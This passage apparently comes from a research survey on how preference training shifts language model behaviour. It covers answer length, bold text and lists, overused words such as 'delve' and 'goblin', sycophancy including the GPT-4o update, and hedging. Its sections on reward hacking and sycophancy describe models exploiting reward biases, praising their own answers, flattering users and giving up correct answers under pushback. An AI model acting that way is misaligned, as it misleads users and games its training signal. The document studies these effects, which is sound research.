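Answer length also depends on the method of optimisation. With the uncorrected reward model, best-of-8 gave answers averaging 148 tokens, while DPO on pairs labelled by the same model gave 254, far beyond the point where the curve flattens. Stronger optimisation pressure may explain some of the difference, which is also consistent with DPO adding length of its own. With the corrected reward model, the averages fell to 125 tokens for best-of-8 and 174 for DPO.

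A curve fitted to reward against length can still miss the relationship that drives drift. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a correction that estimates the local trend of reward against length across a whole set of answers and subtracts it. Over five reward models, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled answers to general prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. On mathematics problems, all five tended to score longer answers higher. Because the policy chooses between answers to the same prompt, its answers can still get longer or shorter when the pooled curve is flat.

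### Do current models still get longer?

Some answers get longer, mainly when developers train on preference data without correcting for length. Ferrara and colleagues used DPO to train models with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters on MultiPref, a dataset of votes by 227 people, and both models' answers became longer. Their method, which estimates the raters' bias separately, removed about half of the increase.

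The underlying data have not changed much since 2023. In a large pool of human preference pairs that *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) examined, the shorter answer won only 40.3% of the time. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model, shows that preferred answers also tended to be longer in its preference data before filtering. This pattern comes partly from human taste and partly from how datasets are built. Many recent datasets take the preferred answers from one model and the rejected answers from another. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that in some such pairings, length alone is enough to identify the preferred answer. A model trained with DPO can then learn to write longer answers without learning what makes the first model better.

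Reward models have changed more. Developers have trained several recent ones to have no length bias, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports signs that some now overcorrect. Other developers add a length penalty during training. This can shorten answers but, as Lamparth and colleagues found, may shift the pressure to another feature, such as expressed confidence. Answers can also get longer without any direct preference for length, as the experiments with headers and bold text showed.

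Most of this evidence comes from open models with at most 8 billion parameters. It is a poor guide to the largest commercial models, where a long answer may be drift or what the developer wanted.

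## Why do lists, bold text and favourite words spread?

Formatting allows a cleaner test than length, because an experimenter can remove the bolding from an answer without changing its content. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected answers from open models and removed one formatting feature at a time. They then had GPT-4 and a range of reward models choose between the two versions, with 200 pairs per feature. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the version with the feature, counting ties as half.

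| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90 | 71 or 76 | 87 | 81 | 87 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99 | 89 | 97 | 78 | 75 |
| Pairwise Llama 3 model | 97 | 94 | 71 | 64 | 85 |
| FsfairX | 96 | 69 | 15 | 29 | 65 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 51 | 55 | 35 | 27 |
| OffsetBias | 78 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 |

The paper gives two different figures for GPT-4's preference for lists. All six of these judges strongly prefer bold text. The only judge in the study that didn't was Zephyr, a model trained with DPO, which chose it 38% of the time. The judges disagree much more about emojis, so a policy would probably use more of them if trained against Skywork-Critic and fewer if trained against FsfairX.

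These judges are all models. The evidence on people comes from about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers. Exclamation marks appeared in 18.5% of winning answers and 15.8% of losing ones. Zhang and colleagues report that people also favoured bold text and lists, though less than GPT-4 did, but that, unlike GPT-4, they didn't favour emojis or links. The winning answers may have been better in other ways, so we can't tell from the votes how much people value the formatting itself. Some of that preference may also be reasonable, since a list can make instructions easier to follow.

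Matched pairs can also be a poor guide to drift, as deletion tests were for length. FsfairX usually scored an answer higher when its exclamation marks were removed. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested the same reward model on ordinary benchmark pairs. It picked the better answer 91% of the time when that answer had more exclamation marks than the other, but only 71% of the time when it had fewer. Exclamation marks probably tend to appear alongside something else that FsfairX rewards, such as length. Part of the difference must come from the second group of pairs being harder, because a much larger reward model's accuracy also fell, from 98% to 91%. Still, a policy trained against FsfairX could end up using more exclamation marks, even though removing them usually raises the score.

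### A few hundred biased comparisons

Zhang and colleagues then deliberately created a format bias. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers that GPT-4 had scored, and deleted every pair containing the formatting under study. A reward model trained on the rest scored the version with lists higher in 51% of matched pairs and the version with bold text higher in 57.5%. Next they added pairs that differed only in formatting and always marked the formatted answer as the winner.

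When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data (at most about 500 pairs), the preference for lists rose to 77.5% and the preference for bold text to 88%. With a fifth as many pairs, the preference for lists still reached 71.5%, but the preference for bold text reached only 61%.

A few hundred pairs can do this because nothing else in the data contradicts them. If the formatted answer wins every comparison in which formatting is the only difference, the Bradley-Terry formula fits best when the gap between the two answers' scores is infinite. The gap stays finite only because training stops after a single pass through the data. An ordinary dataset would also contain pairs in which the plainer answer wins, so the same few hundred pairs would probably have less effect.

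This experiment has features of both explanations of drift. The preference data contained almost no comparisons between lists and plain text, but language models write lists all the time, and the few comparisons produced a consistent error. Sparse data can therefore give a reward model a systematic bias on everyday text. A KL penalty offers little protection, because a policy can exploit that bias without writing anything unusual.

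Deleting the formatted pairs didn't fully remove the problem either. The 57.5% for bold text is only about two standard errors from chance. But when Zhang and colleagues used this cleaned reward model to train a policy with DPO, the policy still used more bold text and more lists than before. The reward model may have kept a preference from earlier training or rewarded something that tends to come with formatting.

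### What the policies did

The next experiments used a reward model with both biases. It gave the higher score to the answer with bold text in 83% of matched pairs, and to the answer with a list in 80%. As N grew in best-of-N sampling from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of answers containing bold text rose from 43% to 52%, and the share containing lists from 57% to 64%.

That is less than the matched pairs might suggest. If the model wrote lists 57% of the time on every prompt, and an answer with a list had an 80% chance of outscoring one without, best-of-2 alone would raise the share to 72%. In practice, many prompts clearly call for a list or clearly don't, so best-of-N has few chances to choose between a list and plain text. Competing answers also differ in content, which can outweigh the formatting.

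Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already had preference training, so the researchers instead ran DPO and PPO on a supervised model that used much less formatting. Every method used the same 60,000 prompts.

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting point | 0.4% | 27% |
| DPO, one round | 4% | 45% |
| DPO, three rounds with fresh answers | 27% | 56% |
| PPO | 23% | 47% |

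The reward model's preference for lists was about as strong as its preference for bold text, but one round of DPO added 18 percentage points of lists and only 4 of bold text. The covariance rule predicts this when one feature starts out common and the other rare. DPO built each training pair from the best and worst of five sampled answers. Bold text had a base rate of 0.4%, so it would appear in at least one of the five on only about 2% of prompts, and the reward model could rarely favour it. Later rounds sampled from a policy that already used more bold text, and by the third round bold text had gained almost as many points as lists. Sampling new answers from the updated policy seems to have mattered more than the number of pairs. After its first 20,000 prompts, multi-round DPO was about as biased as single-round DPO was after 60,000.

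The planted bias may not explain all of this. Two earlier models were trained from the same starting point using reward models without a deliberately planted bias. One reached 42% for bold text and 49% for lists, and the other reached 8% and 57%. The policies' length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general helpfulness, also rose from 10% to 33% after three rounds of DPO. However, GPT-4 judges that benchmark and picks bold text nine times out of ten, so some of the drift will be counted as improvement.

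### Overused words

Words are harder to study than formatting because a writer may have good reasons to repeat them. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as an expression that recurs often but has only a weak connection to what the text needs to communicate. A high count alone doesn't make an expression a tic, since technical writing has to repeat its terms.

The best-known favourite word is "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had suddenly become common without an obvious reason and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. They found 21, including "intricate", "underscores" and "showcasing". "Delves" became almost 70 times as frequent between 2020 and 2024, rising from 0.2 to 14 per million words.

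The words weren't unusually common in Wikipedia, news text or other likely training data. They weren't especially common in any regional variety of English either, which counts against a popular theory that raters in countries such as Nigeria had passed on their local usage. A later study, *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), found that words for ideas such as emphasis and importance are overused in several languages, which is another reason to doubt that theory.

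Human feedback was an obvious possible cause of the overused words, but the first test of it was inconclusive. Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words and found no significant preference overall. Participants disliked abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence, possibly because they already associated the word with AI.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), a larger follow-up, did find a preference. The researchers first had two versions of a small Llama model continue the same 9,853 abstracts. One had only learned to predict text, and the other had gone through instruction tuning and preference training. The second used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the first, and "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4. The researchers then made 30 pairs of abstracts of similar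 length and content, one of which contained many more of the words the trained model favoured. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workforce that AI companies often hire, and discarded almost half of the possible ratings for inattention or haste. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, people chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

That corresponds to a lead of only about 0.1 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. Raising the frequency of "nuanced" 85-fold with such a small lead would take a β of more than 40. The lead for any single word must be even smaller, because the abstracts differed in many words. And when the word-heavy abstract contained "nuanced", people chose it only 46.6% of the time, so feedback from these raters would have made the word rarer. Earlier raters, who had seen less AI writing, may have liked the word more. Or preference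 training may not have caused the increase.

Studies that follow models through each stage of training support that second possibility for some habits. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that the style AI-text detectors pick up is generally strongest after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference optimisation. In scientific abstracts from the open model OLMo, however, removing the style lowered the detection rate by 9 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 22 points after DPO, so preference training may matter more in the kind of writing Juzek and Ward studied.

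*The One-Word Census* (2026) gives an example of preference training making a favourite word less common. When asked to pick a word, OLMo 3.1 32B never answered "serendipity" in 199 valid answers before any post-training. The word appeared after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 7% of answers after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

*Not X, but When* (2026) measured a third pattern, the use of a contrastive construction in Mandarin. Commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 in human writing. Of 12 open models at various stages of training, ten used it less than 0.5 times. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO, as the open developers applied them, don't seem to cause the overuse, but little is public about what commercial developers do differently.

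### The goblin metaphors

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare account by a commercial developer of a verbal tic in its own models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions, about 80 times as many per response as the rest.

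The playful instructions explained part of this. To look for other causes, OpenAI compared answers written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words. This comparison measures the reward gap within each task, as the covariance rule requires.

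Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions as in answers with them. The habit probably spread through the parameters that all prompts share, as the habit of following wrong suggestions did in Soubki and colleagues' models.

OpenAI also describes a loop that could carry the habit from one model to the next:

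1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain creature words.
3. The model uses those words more often.
4. Developers use some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The next model starts out more likely to use the words.

The last step weakens the KL penalty, because it measures distance from a starting model that already has the habit. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of the creatures. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data.

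OpenAI's account leaves out details needed to judge how strong each cause was. It doesn't report how much higher answers with creature words scored, how many datasets the audit covered or how common the words were before training. It also doesn't explain how OpenAI built the Nerdy reward, so the bias may not have come from human comparisons. Most importantly, OpenAI reports no experiment in which it retrained a model without the reward, or with the reward but without the recycled examples. There is good evidence that the reward favoured creature words, but we don't know how much the reward and the recycled examples each contributed to their spread.

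### What makes a bias easy to find

Planting a known bias avoids some of these gaps. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* did this with an AI judge that scores answers against a written list of criteria. Its results therefore don't directly concern reward models trained on human preferences. A second judge added 0.5 to the score whenever an answer showed a chosen feature. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions, and noted when the feature began to dominate the model's answers.

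| Task | Feature earning the bonus | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Warm closing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Stock phrases such as "feel free" | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Words such as "empower" | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | A fixed three-part structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical | Praise for its own answer | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Praise for its own answer | 478 | 0.53 |
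| Instructions | Warm closing phrases | Never | – |
| Medical | A fixed structure | Never | – |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in successful ones. Within each task, the lower the ratio, the later exploitation began. The researchers suggest that a feature found in good answers spreads along with them, while one found in poor answers is held back by their lower scores.

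This is plausible, but six runs are not many, and the odds ratio doesn't measure how common each feature was initially. Under the covariance rule, that starting rate should matter a great deal. The ordinary score runs from 0 to 1, so a bonus of 0.5 outweighs any drop in that score smaller than 0.5. Self-praise probably had a positive reward gap from the first step but took hundreds more steps to spread because the model rarely wrote it. The size of the bonus made less difference. Raising it from 0.3 to 1 moved the start of exploitation from step 133 to step 70 for the stock medical phrases, but only from step 316 to step 262 for the three-part structure.

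How easily the model can produce a feature affects how quickly that feature spreads. When the researchers simply asked for each feature, the model produced the favoured words every time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the required three-part structure only 66% of the time. In most runs, the feature's share rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the start of exploitation, but the three-part structure took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus.

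Self-praise is thus an example of late drift without a data-sparse region, since the second judge gave the same bonus for it throughout training.

Creature words are rare, but they may have spread because the Nerdy instructions made them more likely in the answers the reward applied to. Lists can spread without such instructions because models already write them often.

A policy can learn to exploit a reward bias that nobody planted. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), training with ordinary rubric rewards raised a measure of repeated phrases in a model's writing from 11.5 to 13.6, while a version with pairwise comparisons and a gradual curriculum lowered it to 7.5.

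Some rewarded habits harm performance more than others. In the planted-bias experiments, training without a bonus raised the model's score on a medical benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a bonus for stock phrases raised it only to 44.4, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

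## Why does the model agree with the user more?

Unlike a list, agreement can't be identified from the answer alone, because it depends on what the user said first. Agreement is often correct, so sycophancy refers only to agreement or approval that the facts, or the quality of the user's work, do not justify. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) counts five ways that researchers measure sycophancy, and finds that current research does not check whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

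A model can endorse a false belief, give up a correct answer when the user objects, or praise a poem because the user wrote it. These behaviours can vary independently. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed modes of sycophancy that produced very similar text. A classifier given only the text identified the mode 58% of the time, but the three modes were perfectly separable in the model's internal activations from the 14th layer onwards.

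Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made sycophancy a standard example of RLHF drift with *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, for several forms of sycophancy and found every form in all five. Feedback on arguments and poems became more positive when users said they liked or had written the text. When users attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often analysed it under the wrong name, although they could identify the real author. When challenged with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly conceded a mistake on 98% of questions and GPT-4 on 42%. All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the human preference data.

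### Do people's votes favour agreement?

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then used these comparisons to predict which answer the human chose. It was right on 71.3% of unseen pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

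Other things being equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also helped. An increase from 50% to 56% corresponds to a lead of 0.24 on the Bradley-Terry scale, about the same as the longer answer's advantage in the WebGPT votes.

This regression doesn't distinguish between true and false beliefs, and matching a true belief isn't a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in three sets of human votes. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. The gap in the table is how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

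| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Overall gap | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap on valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap on contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Gap on invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

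Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of pairs in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but only 52% in Community Alignment. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dialogue data, in which crowdworkers act as users. Community Alignment contains votes from five countries, collected to study differences in values.

Some of this preference is for correct responses, since agreeing with a valid claim is usually correct. The invalid moral claims are a better test, but the three datasets give conflicting results on them. These figures are also less certain, because a cell could contain little more than 100 comparisons, which would give a standard error of about 7 points.

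Shapira and colleagues show that, in their idealised model of reward learning, only comparisons between an answer that agrees with a user's false belief and one that corrects it can create a reward gap between the two kinds of answer. A dataset with tens of thousands of pairs may therefore contain few that affect which kind the reward model scores higher.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a negative reward gap, because a few large losses can pull their average score below that of the corrections. The same applies to the lists whose formatting was sometimes broken.

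### What optimisation did to each form

Sharma and colleagues next used the reward model that helped train Claude 2. Anthropic had trained this reward model on human votes for helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. They sampled 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, then applied best-of-N, which picks the answer the reward model scores highest out of N. As N grew, the picked answers were less likely to follow users' wrong suggestions or repeat their misattributions of poems.

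During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, biased feedback and the repetition of users' wrong poem attributions increased, but following users' suggested answers did not. In an older 52-billion-parameter model trained against a different reward model, biased feedback and following suggested answers increased, while repeating wrong attributions showed no clear trend.

Results on the poem test moved in opposite directions under best-of-N and reinforcement learning, even though both used the same reward model. The two experiments started from different models. Reinforcement learning also used its own mix of prompts, so a habit rewarded on other prompts could have spread to poems. Biased feedback is the only form of sycophancy that rose in both reinforcement learning runs.

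A reward model can favour agreement on some prompts and correction on others, and averages over a benchmark hide this. Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap prompt by prompt, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored all 128 with open reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

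Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Answers that corrected the user scored higher on the remaining prompts.

The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on a different model, which had only had supervised fine-tuning. As N increased, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. The covariance rule predicts this pattern, which held even though the gaps came from another model's answers.

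The 30% to 40% figure doesn't determine the total drift, because prompts on which the model is already sure of its answer add little to it. That may be why an existing PPO-trained version of the same model agreed with users more often over the full set of prompts, even though correcting the user scored higher on most of them.

The measured gaps may also reflect style. The instruction to support the user could have produced a warmer or more assertive tone, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for sentiment or length. Some cases are also not real errors, such as an example prompt that asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue.

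These answers are ordinary, which matters for choosing between the two explanations of drift. The questions are simple, the base models already agree with users some of the time, and best-of-N cannot move far from what a base model writes. A rise in sycophancy under these conditions is evidence of a systematic bias, though the direction of that bias depends on the prompt.

### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. The rollout finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, so OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday.

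In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI initially attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

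The covariance rule shows how this could happen. Under weak optimisation pressure, the reward gap of a combined signal is the weighted average of the separate gaps. If the primary reward model scores agreement 0.5 points lower and the thumbs signal scores it 1 point higher, the combined gap becomes positive once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight. The numbers are invented, but they show that a policy can become more sycophantic even though the primary reward model still penalises sycophancy.

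OpenAI calls its account an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and neither post describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal. Memory may have contributed separately, since OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that, without further training, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

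Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. Users' votes were part of both the reward and the testing, so the testing could easily share the reward's bias.

### Which stage of training adds sycophancy?

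A model can be sycophantic before preference training begins. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of its reinforcement learning. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on every major checkpoint of three open models. The table shows the change in percentage points between supervised fine-tuning and the end of preference training, which used DPO or a variant.

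| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer after a rebuttal | −5.4 | +3.3 | −5.8 |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 0.0 | +2.2 | +7.2 |
| Validating users and accepting their premises | −2.4 | +4.0 | −0.8 |

Scores rose in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Supervised fine-tuning made a much bigger difference on two of the tests, raising agreement with users' opinions from about 72% to 80–92% and the social score in the last row from 41–53% to 75–84%. The largest later increase came after preference training, when a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards raised OLMo 3's agreement with opinions by another 11.7 points.

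These results count against the claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in these models, but they don't rule out human votes as a cause of sycophancy in general. OLMo 3's preference pairs came from AI judgments and from pairing different models' answers. Developers also often use existing models' answers for supervised fine-tuning, so a new model can inherit sycophancy that an older one acquired from human feedback, much as the habit of mentioning goblins may have passed from one OpenAI model to the next.

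Earlier studies disagreed about whether base models are sycophantic, partly because they measured different behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated two of them in 13 checkpoints from five model families. They gave each model a multiple-choice question with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and read off the probability of each option. Two quantities matter:

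- the lead, which is the log-odds of the model's own answer over the suggested one before the claim appears
- the push, which is how much the claim reduces that lead.

The answer switches to B only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Post-training made the lead two to twenty times as large. A trained model can therefore change its answer less often than its base model, even if it gives the user's claim as much weight or more.

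Every base model already moved towards the suggested answer, and it moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Merely mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement, so much of the effect wasn't deference.

When the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers, but every post-trained checkpoint gave them up more often than its base model did at the same level of certainty. When the user named an alternative in the second turn, post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question.

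The tendency to agree with the user appeared at supervised fine-tuning. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3, while in OLMo 2 it grew at each later stage. In Yang and colleagues' rebuttal test, preference training also reduced it in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo 3, so the effect seems to depend on the training recipe. Base models gave in much more often in this test than in Yao and colleagues', probably because its rebuttals escalated to justifications and citations, which base models treat as evidence.

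*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a much larger effect for OLMo 3, whose rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO. Separate training runs on the two parts of the preference data showed that most of the increase came from pairs whose preferred and rejected answers were written by different models. The trained model's sycophancy depended on the ratio between those two models' own rates of sycophancy. If the model that wrote the preferred answers is the more sycophantic of the two, DPO can make the trained model more sycophantic even if no rater chose agreement over truth.

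### Do raters want agreement, miss the error or share the belief?

When human raters favour a sycophantic answer, they could have several reasons. They may like an answer that supports the user, even if they know the user is wrong. They may not notice the error. Or they may share the user's false belief and think the answer is correct.

Sharma and colleagues' experiment with 266 common misconceptions gives some evidence that reward models can favour answers that agree with the user. For each misconception, they wrote a bare correction and generated two other answers, a correction with an explanation and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. Claude 2's reward model preferred the agreeing answer to the bare correction 95% of the time. This preference probably reflects the difference in detail more than the difference in truth, because the bare correction explained nothing and the agreeing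 answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples. The reward model usually preferred the explained correction to the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time.

Crowdworkers also mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who had stated the false belief, and they could not look anything up. A wish to see users supported would not obviously grow with difficulty, so the pattern suggests that raters missed the errors or shared the false beliefs, but it doesn't show which. For example, one of the hardest misconceptions is that Georgia produces the most peaches in the United States. A rater who already believes this and a rater who has no idea but is persuaded by an answer that repeats it will make the same choice. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask raters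 what they believe before showing them the answers.

Missing knowledge only partly explains why the reward model favours sycophantic answers. Sharma and colleagues also used it to score answers after adding an opening exchange in which the user asked for the truth and the assistant agreed to give it. Best-of-N sampling with these scores produced less sycophancy than with the ordinary scores. The reward model could therefore distinguish some sycophantic answers from truthful ones, but it did not penalise the sycophantic ones enough unless the prompt asked for honesty.

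Voters seem most likely to want agreement on moral claims. Missing factual knowledge can't easily explain the 23-point gap on invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena. The voters there are users judging answers to their own prompts, and someone who asks whether they were right to cut off a friend may prefer to hear yes. But these voters presumably also believe what they wrote, so wanting agreement is nearly the same as sharing the belief.

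Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models and policies should be more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers. A person who states a misconception usually believes it, while an independent rater often won't. The GPT-4o episode fits this conjecture because ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts. The gap on invalid moral claims also fits, since it is larger in Chatbot Arena than in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers only play the role of users.

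Neither the GPT-4o update nor the comparison between datasets tests the conjecture, because the update changed several things at once and the datasets differ in their prompts, instructions and models as well as their raters. On contested moral claims, the gap between HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena is only 5 points, and over all claims it is slightly reversed. To test the conjecture properly, researchers would need to show the same prompts and answers to the person who wrote each prompt and to a stranger, then train a separate reward model on each set of votes. Even if the conjecture is right, using independent raters would not remove errors that most people share.

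The reward can also favour sycophancy even when raters make no mistakes and don't prefer agreement. If most users' claims in the data are valid, careful raters will often choose the agreeing answer because it is correct. A reward model may then learn to reward agreement itself, much as Soubki and colleagues' small models learned to follow suggestions.

An AI judge's grading instructions can also make a model agree with the user more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values likely to favour sycophancy, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, and wrote grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed them. They then used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model against each version. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasised values agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often than those trained with the suppressed ones. Values chosen at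 random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

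## Does the model hedge more or less?

Instructions to raters can also affect how much doubt a model expresses. In 2022 OpenAI noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much, while later studies mostly found that models sounded too sure. But these studies don't all measure the same behaviour.

Suppose a user asks when the first practical steam engine appeared. "I think it was 1712" contains a verbal hedge, a word or phrase that marks doubt. "1712, and I'm 60% sure" includes a stated confidence, which researchers can compare with how often the model is right. "Steam power emerged gradually as engineers built on earlier ideas" expresses no doubt, but it is so vague that it could hardly be wrong. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) describes vagueness as making many non-specific claims instead of a few specific ones, and reports that reward models favour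 it more than people do.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that reports 70% confidence on 50 questions and gets 35 of them right. Its numbers are perfectly calibrated, but if it words every answer as "The answer is X", users will trust it too much.

### Too many hedges in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT "can overly hedge". Given a simple question, it sometimes said that there was no one answer and listed several, even when the context made one fairly clear. In their example, a user asks what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode, but InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the result accurately, listed factors such as the cannonball's size and density, and offered outcomes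 ranging from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" suggests that InstructGPT's hedging came partly from the instructions given to labellers. Labellers were told to reward epistemic humility, or honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, so they may have tended to reward answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. This is an early description of a systematic bias, but the evidence is thin. The paper gives an example without counting how often the model hedges, and it compares InstructGPT with GPT-3 rather than with the supervised model from which RLHF started.

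InstructGPT made a different mistake when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It accepted the false premise and described several theories about the benefits. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their models didn't generalise well to such questions because few training prompts contained false premises.

The pumpkin answer also shows why hedging is hard to count. It opens by stating flatly that prediction is impossible, which a search for phrases such as "I'm not sure" would miss.

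### Raters who disliked hedges

Other preference data pushed in the opposite direction. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) distinguished plain statements ("It's Nouakchott") from strengthened ones ("I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott") and weakened ones ("I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott"). They scored each kind with an open reward model from OpenAssistant and counted strengthening and weakening phrases in four datasets used to train it. Separately, they showed 25 people hard trivia questions with the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked them whether they would rely on the AI's answer or look up the answer themselves.

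| | Plain | Strengthened | Weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the reward model | 4.03 | 0.82 | −1.86 |
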